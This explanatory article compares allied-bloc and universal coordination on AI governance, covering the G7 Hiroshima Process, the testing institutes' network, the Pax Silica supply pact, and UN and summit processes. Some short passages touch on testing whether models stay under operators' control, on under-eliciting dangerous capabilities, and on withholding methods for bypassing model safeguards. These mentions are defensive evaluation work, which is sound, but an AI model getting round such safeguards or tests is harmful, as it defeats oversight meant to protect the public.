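# Allied and Universal Coordination in International AI Governance

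## International coordination on AI and the question of who takes part

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is joint work by two or more states to set rules for AI, test it, control the supply of its components or limit its development. It began with statements of principle. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, issued AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, followed with a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Since 2023 governments have added summits, expert panels, a treaty and new organisations.

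The United States and China matter more than other states. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document from the UK Government Office for Science, states that only American or Chinese laboratories have the money, talent, power and infrastructure to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the thinking work people do) within five years. The two countries also lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Since September 2026, the US government's official term for advanced AI has been "super intelligence".

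The United States has many allies, but China is not one of them. A government that wants joint rules on AI can therefore agree on them with its allies without China, or seek an arrangement that includes China.

### What states coordinate on

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from an American foreign-policy think tank, divides international AI governance into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting norms and standards, sharing the benefits with poorer countries, and maintaining collective security. Within these broad functions, states can act together on five specific matters.

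A standard is an agreed way to build, document or check an AI system. If several states adopt the same one, a company can build for all their markets at once and regulators can compare their findings. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for governments to align their policies.

Model testing means examining a system, ideally before its release, to learn what harm it could do and whether it stays under its operators' control. Governments have a reason to pool this work because each new set of tests adds information that the developer may not have. Developers understand little about how their own general-purpose models operate, according to an expert report that Kerry and colleagues cite.

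An incident warning is a message from one government to another that an AI system has malfunctioned or been misused. It requires much less of a state than a common test does. Rivals have their own reason to exchange such warnings, since a government whose power grid fails without explanation may mistake an accident for an attack.

Every state could adopt the same testing standard, but controls on chip exports cannot include every state because they need a target. Frontier AI runs on advanced chips that very few places can make, and GO-Science puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced semiconductors at over 90 per cent. Supplier states have to act together for an export control to hold, because a buyer refused by one supplier can otherwise go to another.

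Limits on AI development range from a cap on the computing power a developer may use to a complete halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares a coordinated worldwide halt on dangerous development with three other courses: a US national project that leads to American dominance, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which states keep one another's AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with it. Both the halt, which states would agree to, and the national project could lead to an international regime. Under the national project, the United States would advance its own AI while keeping powerful AI from its adversaries, chiefly China, and a decisive lead might then let it impose its own regime on other states.

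### Scenario planning and the scenario axis

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners describe several contrasting futures and ask how a policy would fare in each. These scenarios are not predictions, and GO-Science declines to estimate the likelihood of its own.

Scenario planning starts with a list of forces that could shape the future. Planners keep the ones that are both important and uncertain, which they call critical uncertainties, and turn each into a scenario axis, a variable whose values distinguish one imagined future from another. GO-Science's *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet for people who run scenario workshops, covers the simplest method, in which two axes cross to form four scenarios. Participants describe each uncertainty as "a continuum between two opposite and uncertain outcomes".

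Larger exercises use more axes and then have to discard some of the combinations. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), first drawn up in 2023, used five axes with two extremes each, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations. That left 13, from which experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The choice of axes considerably affects the final scenarios. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), scenarios within one class of threat vary about as much as scenarios from different classes, which suggests that the axes are more critical to planning than the class labels.

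International AI governance is commonly placed on a single scale from weak to strong. At the weak end, states race one another and share little, while at the strong end they accept common rules, perhaps with inspections. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a scale of 1 to 5 for "Global Cooperation" in its 2023 set of five scenarios, which scored 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. None scored higher partly because, as GO-Science explains, the team deliberately left out largely benign futures.

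The 2026 set has six axes, and global cooperation is again one of them. A score of 1 means that rivalry drives fragmentation and conflict and disrupts the supply of AI hardware. A score of 5 means that nations still compete strategically but agree on shared governance standards, and supply chains are fairly stable. "Open Frontier", a future largely split into American-led and Chinese-led spheres, scores 2. "Augmented Growth" gets the top score, though the accompanying chart description puts it at around 4. In that future, allies including the European Union and the Five Eyes (an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries) have set shared safety standards for the most capable systems, but compliance with wider international baselines is only partial. The paragraph on cooperation mentions suspicion that "certain nations" are subverting the measures but does not name China.

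*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, uses five named scenarios rather than a numbered scale. These include "Arms Race", which represents competition between the United States and China, and "Diplomacy", which represents international cooperation.

### Two worlds with the same score

A hypothetical scenario, the "allied world", shows what a single axis can leave out. In this scenario, by 2030, ten allies, including the United States, bar their developers from releasing any new frontier AI model until it passes required tests. China does not take part.

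In a hypothetical joint world, the same tests, inspectors and penalties would also bind China, and any state that accepts them could join. A planner who scores both worlds on the strength of international governance would find their rules equally strict and might give each a 4 out of 5.

In the joint world, a developer in California and a competitor in Hangzhou both wait for test results before releasing a model, while in the allied world only the California developer has to wait. If the Chinese model is then released as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it, people in the ten allied countries may be running it untested the same afternoon.

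The allied and joint worlds also differ in who feels threatened, which the score of 4 does not reflect. In the allied world, officials in Beijing could see rivals writing the rules without them, and those rivals may later use the rules to keep Chinese products out. Officials in the ten capitals could worry that they are losing their lead by being cautious. The joint world eases both fears but adds another, because each side has to trust that the other really runs the tests and that foreign inspectors will not steal its secrets.

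The example assumes the tests are fixed. It leaves open whether China would accept them and whether they would stay as strict after a negotiation with China.

### Terms for who takes part and how far

In allied-bloc coordination, states chosen for their alignment work together on AI rules, testing or supply controls and leave out a rival power. For example, seven rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers through the G7's Hiroshima Process.

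Universal coordination means arrangements that any state may join and that aim to include both the United States and China, such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI. An arrangement with only eleven members can still be universal in this sense if it meets both conditions.

Bilateral coordination means arrangements between the United States and China alone. In early 2025, Kerry and colleagues described it as tentative and narrow, and said its most concrete work was on avoiding unintended conflict from autonomous weapons.

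The depth of an arrangement is how much it changes what its members do. Arrangements range from shallow ones, such as a yearly meeting where ministers exchange views, to deep ones, such as a binding cap on computing power that foreign inspectors check.

Breadth is the share of the world's states that take part, and coverage is the share of frontier AI capability, such as computing power, that those states hold. An agreement can have much more of one than the other. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted the organization's AI recommendation in 2021, but the United States was not then a member. It rejoined in July 2023 and had still not adopted the text by March 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment. An agreement between the United States and China would include only about 1 per cent of states (two of 193) but have very high coverage. Kerry and colleagues cite estimates that put total AI investment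 at $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany combined. The United States and China account for about 95 per cent of that sum, though investment is only a rough measure of capability and the sum covers just four countries.

The entry rule is the test a state must pass to join. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions by entry rule, using four categories: shared values, capability, region and statehood alone. The Global Partnership on AI requires shared democratic values, while WAICO, which China proposed in July 2025, would require only that a member be a sovereign state. Their table also labels three cases as clubs, including the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. They also score "membership breadth" from 0 for a club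 to 1 for a universal body, but this score reflects how open a body is by design. WAICO scores 1.00 on its proposal alone, without an official list of members, so the score does not measure breadth in the sense used above.

Applied to the two worlds, the terms give this:

| | Allied world | Joint world |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Allied-bloc | Universal |
| Depth | Binding tests before release | Binding tests before release |
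| Breadth | 10 of 193 states, about 5% | 11 of 193 states, about 6% |
| Coverage | American and allied developers | American, allied and Chinese developers |
| Entry rule | Alignment with the members | Statehood and acceptance of the tests |

Breadth is nearly the same in both columns, because including China adds only one state. Most of the difference China makes appears under coverage.

### Small groups and overlapping bodies

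Diplomats call a small group chosen for a purpose "minilateral", a play on "multilateral". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition of multilateralism, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles that specify proper conduct for a class of actions. The members of a minilateral group may be allies, but they need not be. The Carnegie Endowment counts the G20, which includes both the United States and China, among the minilateral groupings that deal with climate change.

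No single body is in charge of AI. Scholars call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same broad issue with no hierarchy among them. Guey and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 article by Kal Raustiala and David Victor. Climate change is a familiar example. A UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks and a coalition of cities each handle part of the problem.

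Proposals differ on whether one central body or a network of many should govern AI. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the co-founders of the AI company OpenAI have called for one body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to consolidate and prefer a network, which can adapt faster and survive the failure of any one part. They point to the internet, which runs without a central governing body. Carnegie Endowment also considers a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions, well suited to AI, because states can choose different partners for different problems and can start before any treaty exists. Its paper describes drawbacks too: bodies duplicate one another's work or leave gaps between them, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival.

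The main international bodies and processes of 2023 to 2026 include the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and the Global Partnership on AI. Another is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The list also includes the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the BRICS group of emerging economies have each issued their own texts.

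## Coordination among allies

As of the end of 2026, aligned states coordinate on AI through several groups. The G7's Hiroshima Process sets voluntary rules for developers, and an international network of AI safety institutes works on methods for testing models. The US-led Pax Silica pact aims to secure the chips, minerals and energy needed for AI. None of these groups includes China or places legal obligations on its members.

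### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). On 30 October 2023 they agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, lists the code's eleven actions. Under the code, developers should identify the risks of their systems, monitor them for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly and share information with others. They should also secure their systems, mark AI-generated content so that people can trace its origin, and protect the data they feed in. The remaining actions concern risk-management policies, safety research, technical standards and the use of AI on global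 problems.

The code is voluntary, but the G7 wanted to know who was following it, so in March 2024 its ministers asked the OECD to find a way to monitor this. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries and opened the final version, the Reporting Framework, on 7 February 2025.

A company that takes part answers a fixed set of questions based on the eleven actions. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions cover matters such as how the company assesses and manages risk, how it reports incidents and what information it shares. The OECD publishes the answers on a public website, and in 2025 it analysed the first round as a whole. Its description of the framework does not mention anyone checking a company's answers against its conduct.

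Seventeen organisations published reports on 22 April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Meta and xAI, two other American developers of large models, were not in that first group. By 4 May 2026 the total had reached 25. This small number understates the framework's coverage, because few companies build frontier models and several of them were in the first group.

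G7 ministers have shown some dissatisfaction with the reports. In Montréal in December 2025, they asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. At their 2026 meeting in Paris, France promised talks with the OECD and members of the institutes' network on making different frameworks for AI risk assessment easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. For example, one developer might rate the danger of misuse as low after a month of outside testing, and another might give the same rating after an internal meeting. A reader who sees only the ratings cannot tell how thorough each assessment was.

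In June 2025 CAIDP welcomed the first reports as "a meaningful step toward greater public accountability", but it raised a more basic objection that voluntary commitments cannot give the legal clarity that human rights need. It urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. Clearer and more comparable reports would not meet that objection, because companies would still choose what to say about themselves, and a company with something to hide could decline to file a report.

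The main change in the 2026 revision, Version 2.0, is that the OECD now invites reports from organisations across the AI industry, including those that deploy other companies' systems. They can file at any time, and the next review will include reports received by 1 September 2026. This will probably raise the number of reports more than it raises knowledge of frontier AI. A bank can describe how it supervises its chatbot, but it knows little about how the developer tested the underlying model.

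Japan also launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024, which extends beyond the G7. By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions, equal to about a third of the world's states. Governments join by supporting "the spirit" of the process. A parallel Partners' Community has 38 organisations, mostly companies and international bodies.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) set out voluntary activities for its members in its Action Plan of March 2026. Much of the plan consists of workshops, seminars and training. For instance, Thailand's foreign ministry would host a workshop with the OECD to try out a policy toolkit and gather views from Southeast Asia, and the World Bank and Japan would run courses on AI skills. In a project with more bearing on rules, Singapore's media and technology regulator would work with Japan to map the Hiroshima code onto ASEAN's AI guide.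 Such a mapping compares two texts action by action, so that a company that follows one can see how much of the other it already meets.

Some entries in the plan describe work that companies were doing anyway. Anthropic's entry lists its transparency website, its economic index and its existing safety policy, and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI lists an information website it already runs. The Friends Group has a broad membership, but a government can join without changing anything at home.

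### The institutes' network

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models or study how to test them. In November 2024, ten members combined this work through a network of the institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. France takes part both directly and through the EU.

Members have also tested the same models together, which requires them to agree on a method first. Suppose institutes in London and Tokyo each give one model the same 100 hacking tasks. London lets the model try each task ten times and counts any success, while Tokyo allows a single attempt. London might report 60 successes and Tokyo 25 without either institute making a mistake, and a minister who read both results would not know how dangerous the model was.

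The network finished its first best-practice document around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the document. Evaluators should first define what they want to learn and choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that suit it. They should then keep their results comparable by attending to the model's run settings and the criteria for scoring its answers. The document also covers how to keep logs and track down errors in a test.

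Another part covers capability elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. An evaluator who words a question badly, or withholds a tool the model could use, may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a skill that a more patient user could draw out. If the skill is dangerous, that error gives false reassurance. The network advises refining the elicitation over repeated rounds.

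The network wrote the document for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer). It is guidance and does not give any institute the power to see a model before release or to hold it back. A government that wants either power has to get it from its own legislature or by agreement with the developer.

In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, the network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Britain became Network Coordinator, which lets it help shape the joint work. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the pace of AI development and the network's long-term priorities. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of making trust the foundation of progress and did not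 mention danger.

The new name suits the network's existing work, since it had exchanged knowledge about evaluation from the start. But it also signals a smaller commitment. An institute can measure how often a model helps a user plan an attack without judging how often is too often, whereas "safety" in the old name implied that somebody would eventually make that judgement.

Dangerous capabilities have still stayed on the agenda. For the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute wrote a paper arguing that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test, but withhold sensitive details such as test questions on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyber datasets, and working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. These details could help someone misuse AI. Publishing test questions can also make the test unreliable, because a later model may be trained on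 them and memorize the answers.

Singapore's institute pointed out that people use AI models with instructions, tools and data attached, so testing a model alone may miss risks that appear only when these parts work together. The French institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first identify the decision their results will inform, then run light tests, and go deeper only where those show something. The network plans to write further guidance, particularly on agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

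### Pax Silica

The US State Department convened the first Pax Silica summit in Washington in December 2025. According to MeriTalk, Qatar became the eighth country to sign the founding declaration on 12 January 2026, after the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. India signed in February and the Philippines joined in April. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that the European Commission, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had joined by the June summit, and that several Latin American countries and Kazakhstan were about to follow. Paraguay became the 26th signatory in October, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026).

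The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of intent. Its signatories want to work together on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and applications. They undertake to reduce "excessive dependencies", to try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, and to act against unfair trade practices such as dumping (selling abroad at artificially low prices). They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", which links the supply pact to export controls.

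*Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites International Energy Agency figures in which China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. A country that buys most of its gallium or graphite from China has to consider what would happen if China stopped selling. One remedy is to open mines and refineries elsewhere, and much of Pax Silica consists of plans to do this.

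The results so far are modest. The first infrastructure project is a 16.2-square-kilometre industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity* links to the country's minerals and electronics industry. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) looked for records of the money but could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. After the June summit, Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found "few tangible outcomes to date" and called for firm investments before the pact's first anniversary.

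Another project, the "Silicon Highway", would start with cargo passing through Panama. Shippers would give each consignment a hard-to-forge cryptographic record, software would compare the manifest with customs and shipping data, and low-risk cargo would move faster. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for the project, though Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed award by mid-November. Bean points out that tracking goods in real time could also help governments enforce export controls on AI chips. The system can expose a shipment whose final buyer is not the company named on the form.

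In June, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. CAIDP, by contrast, wants the G7 to turn its code into enforceable law. Allied coordination does not always lead to stricter rules, and some governments that support the Hiroshima code have also promised to regulate lightly. Some countries participated only partly. The Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) announced that Estonia had signed the AI declaration and joined Pax Silica as an observer.

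#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration, in which they state what they want to protect and resolve to form working groups.

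The first thing to protect is "sensitive technologies", defined to include goods, software, materials and knowledge, and their components and means of production. A technology is sensitive if hostile actors could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. It is also sensitive if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' economic or national security.

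A machine for making advanced chips clearly fits the definition. A process for refining a scarce mineral might also fit, even if it has no military use, because a rival that acquired it could gain economic leverage. The definition does not list items, set a numerical threshold, or identify the hostile actors. American controls on AI chips, by contrast, set performance limits, so an exporter can look up whether a product needs a licence. Each of the ten governments remains free to decide what to protect under the rationale they agreed on.

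The second category, critical infrastructure, covers the systems that AI supply chains depend on, including ports, transport, communications, energy and the digital platforms that manage them. It also includes the data that flows through these systems. An outside company that ran a container port's software could therefore raise concern even if it never handled a chip, because it would know what was being shipped and to whom.

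The signatories proposed working groups on five subjects: policies that favour innovation, the adoption of AI in important industries, cooperation on supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. WAM, the UAE's state news agency, reported in *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) that participants discussed what the groups might deliver within six months. As a compromise on vocabulary, the text uses the American term "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

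More signatures may follow. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, expected Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission to sign soon after the ceremony, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Standard's editorial, published the week after the summit in Shenzhen, still counted ten signatories. Without the Netherlands, a pact to protect chipmaking technology has an obvious gap, because the country is home to ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits on the most advanced chips.

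#### Whether the pact aims to exclude China

The State Department's launch statement, carried by LatestLY, described Pax Silica as "not about isolating others". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* quotes a source familiar with the San Francisco text who cautions against reading too much into it, since its language does not single out China.

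In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg more bluntly presented the pact as part of an effort to win the AI race and described supply chains as weapons in the hands of America's "opponents". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) also describes it as a coalition to compete with China. Israel was open about the pact's protective purpose. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* names preventing unauthorised transfers of knowledge as a central objective. VOA (2026) reported that China opposes exclusive groupings.

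The official description accurately reflects the text of the two declarations, neither of which names China or forbids a sale to anybody. But governments can exclude a rival without naming it, and the signatories of a pact that protects technology from "hostile actors" on behalf of "aligned partners" must have some idea of who is hostile. China is the most plausible candidate, given its absence from the 26 signatories and Helberg's own account of the race.

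### How allied the members are

Pax Silica is hardly an alliance in the ordinary sense of states bound by defence treaties. Of the nine countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have long-standing defence treaties with Washington. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE work with the United States on security to varying degrees but are outside that system of treaties. India and the UAE also belong to BRICS, of which China is a leading member.

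A defence treaty is not required for membership of Pax Silica, and Canada's case shows that having one is not enough to secure it. Canada belongs to the G7, NATO and the Five Eyes, has a seat in the institutes' network, and borders the United States. Yet it was only a guest when Pax Silica began, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, and Bean lists its continued absence among the criticisms of the pact.

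The list makes more sense in terms of what each country can contribute. Japan makes chipmaking equipment and materials, South Korea dominates advanced memory chips, and Australia has critical minerals. The UAE has money to invest, and Mubadala, one of its state funds, is among the proposed backers of the Pax Silica Fund. Paraguay offers minerals and cheap hydroelectric power, and Panama has the canal. Capability cannot be the only criterion, however, because China has more refining capacity than any of them. Washington must also trust members to share what they have.

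That trust has limits, and it does not require a country to give up other partners. Singapore signed at San Francisco and within days was discussing practical AI projects with Beijing, while Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety. These governments are aligned with the United States on protecting a supply chain but decide other matters for themselves.

Neither alliance nor technical strength obviously explains Kenya's seat in the institutes' network, because Kenya has no defence treaty with most of the other members and builds no frontier models. Its membership gives the network a member in Africa, which matters because the network's methods are meant to work across borders and languages. Singapore's seat is easier to understand because its institute produces research that the others use. The network is "allied" mainly in the sense that China is outside it and its members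 already cooperated closely before it existed.

"Allied" describes the Friends Group least well. Egypt's communications ministry helps lead one of the group's knowledge-sharing projects, and Egypt, like India, is in BRICS. With 66 members that need only support the spirit of a voluntary code, the group looks almost universal. It still counts as allied because seven governments wrote the code in 2023, and the Friends later supported a text they had not negotiated. The 2026 Action Plan includes nothing aimed at bringing China in.

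"Allied" describes how a group is designed and is only a rough guide to each member's loyalties. The term fits Pax Silica because its participants present themselves as aligned partners and its purpose includes protection against outsiders. It fits the G7 because the members are few and share a political system. Governments with looser ties to either group join for investment, training or a chance to be heard in Washington and Tokyo, and they would not necessarily take sides in a crisis.

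### Sharing knowledge and denying goods

A group that excludes China can still share its work with China. The Hiroshima code, the company reports on the OECD's website and the network's best-practice document are all public, so Chinese developers can use them as freely as American developers can. But Chinese developers have no say in what these documents contain, which is a real disadvantage if the documents later become the basis of market rules.

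Groups of this kind share knowledge, and their members lose nothing and may gain when outsiders use it. If a developer in Hangzhou follows the network's advice on elicitation and finds a dangerous capability in its model before release, people in London and Seoul are safer too.

A supply-denying group, by contrast, tries to keep certain goods or know-how from outsiders. It fails to the extent that they obtain them, as when the same developer gets restricted chips through a trading company in a third country. Such a group also needs every important supplier to take part, so a pact to withhold chipmaking machines achieves little without the Netherlands. The institutes' network doesn't have this constraint and can write a good testing guide without Italy.

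Few groups do only one of these things, so it is safer to sort activities than organisations:

| Activity | Group | Can an outsider use the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct and company reports | Hiroshima Process | Yes, both are public |
| Guidance on testing models | Institutes' network | Yes, the document is public |
| Test questions on weapons and cyberattacks | Institutes' network | Not if members follow Canada's advice |
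| New mines, refineries and industrial zones | Pax Silica | Possibly, as a customer |
| Joint work on enforcing technology protection | Pax Silica | No, since it exists to prevent access |

Canada's advice shows that people who share knowledge also withhold some of it, though for a different reason than export controls do. The Canadian institute wants to keep dangerous details from the public, at home and abroad, because anyone could misuse them. Export controls distinguish between buyers by nationality or declared end use, so a chip that is freely sold in Tokyo may be prohibited in Shanghai.

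Pax Silica's building projects do not deny anybody anything either. A new refinery in the Philippines adds to the world's supply of a mineral and reduces China's hold over its customers. Beijing might see Pax Silica as an attempt to take away a source of influence, but Chinese factories can keep using China's own supply, so Chinese developers have the same materials as before. Pax Silica's members are partly trying to protect themselves in case China cuts off their supplies, since it has already tightened its export controls on rare earths.

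It is therefore unclear how much Pax Silica restricts sales in practice. It has no common list of restricted goods and no joint licensing office, and each national government still decides whether to refuse a sale. Within a day of the San Francisco signing, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard, but that was an American measure and did not need the other nine signatories. The pact adds a promise to help enforce one another's controls, a shared reason for having them, and perhaps a cargo-tracking system that could detect evasion.

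The working group on security and resilience could change this. If it produces a common list of sensitive technologies, or an arrangement under which one member's customs officers stop goods that another member has restricted, Pax Silica will have become a supply-denying group in practice as well as in purpose. If it instead issues advice on protecting data centres from hackers, most of which would be just as useful to Chinese data centres, its work will be closer to that of the institutes' network.

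## Coordination open to every state

An arrangement is universal by rule if every state may join, and universal in fact if it includes every state that matters for its work. A treaty on testing frontier models could be open to every state, but many of the leading models would go untested if the United States stayed out.

Which states need to take part depends on the task. A programme to teach AI skills needs the countries that lack those skills, while a testing scheme needs the countries where developers build the models. A pact on chips needs Taiwan, the main producer of advanced chips, but Taiwan is not a UN member, so an organisation can admit every UN member and still lack it.

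An arrangement counts as universal coordination if it aims to include the United States and China, even if one or both stay out. So far, the forums in which both countries have taken part have required very little of either.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting. The resolution, whose Russian version is titled *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы* (2025), follows from the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, so they do not cover autonomous weapons.

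The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Their task is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and to publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. For example, the panel could report that new models give beginners more help with cyberattacks than older ones did, but it could not tell governments to ban those models.

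The Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The other 72 member states did not vote. Two of the members are Chinese and two are American, so American scientists serve on the panel despite their government's opposition.

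The vote did not split states into an American camp and a Chinese one. Japan and Britain work with the United States in the institutes' network and in Pax Silica, yet they voted with China for a UN scientific panel. Paraguay, the only state to join the United States in voting no, signed up to Pax Silica eight months later.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, which the United Nations (2026) presents as a platform for all governments. Its first co-chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. López called it a universal forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, and the organisers wanted tangible outcomes. The official purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance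 inaugural meeting*, is more modest. Governments are to discuss cooperation and share lessons, to narrow digital divides and help AI serve the UN's development goals.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants, perhaps because the EEAS counted differently. Even the lower country count equals about 84 per cent of the UN's membership.

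The scientific panel presented its annual report in an hour-long session on the first morning, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Ministers then made speeches. Smaller sessions covered themes including AI's social, economic and cultural effects and ways to close the gap between countries through training and digital access, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* describes.

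The meeting produced a summary written by the two co-chairs. At an event reported by the Global Network Initiative, Tammsaar had described the Dialogue as having three phases: preparation, the meeting, and the summary and follow-up. Unlike a declaration, a co-chairs' summary does not require governments to negotiate its wording or sign it. The chairs record what they heard and where they think opinions are converging. A government can ignore any paragraph it dislikes, so the text is easy to produce but leaves every state free to carry on as before.

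CADE lists divides between countries, infrastructure, human rights, child protection and international cooperation as recurring themes. Many speakers wanted developing countries to go beyond access to AI and gain the capacity to build, shape and govern it. For example, Togo's health ministry could get access by buying a chatbot subscription, but it would also need test data, computers and people who can run the test to find out whether the chatbot gives safe advice in Ewe, one of the country's main languages.

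These priorities reflect who attended. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but nearly all have schools, hospitals and tax offices that could use AI. A meeting of 163 delegations will naturally spend much of its time on what most of them need. Limits on the most capable models directly concern a few countries, which can discuss them elsewhere. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

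### The AI summits

The AI summits began outside the UN. The host government drafts a text and decides whom to invite, so states have no automatic right to attend. The organisers have nonetheless tried from the start to include both the United States and China.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop policies in response, with each government deciding the content of its own.

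On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers to cooperate on testing models before and after release. The Bletchley Declaration had more signatories, but the testing agreement came closer to changing what companies do before selling a model.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI and a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to the network of AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate text agreeing to work on thresholds, meaning the level of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

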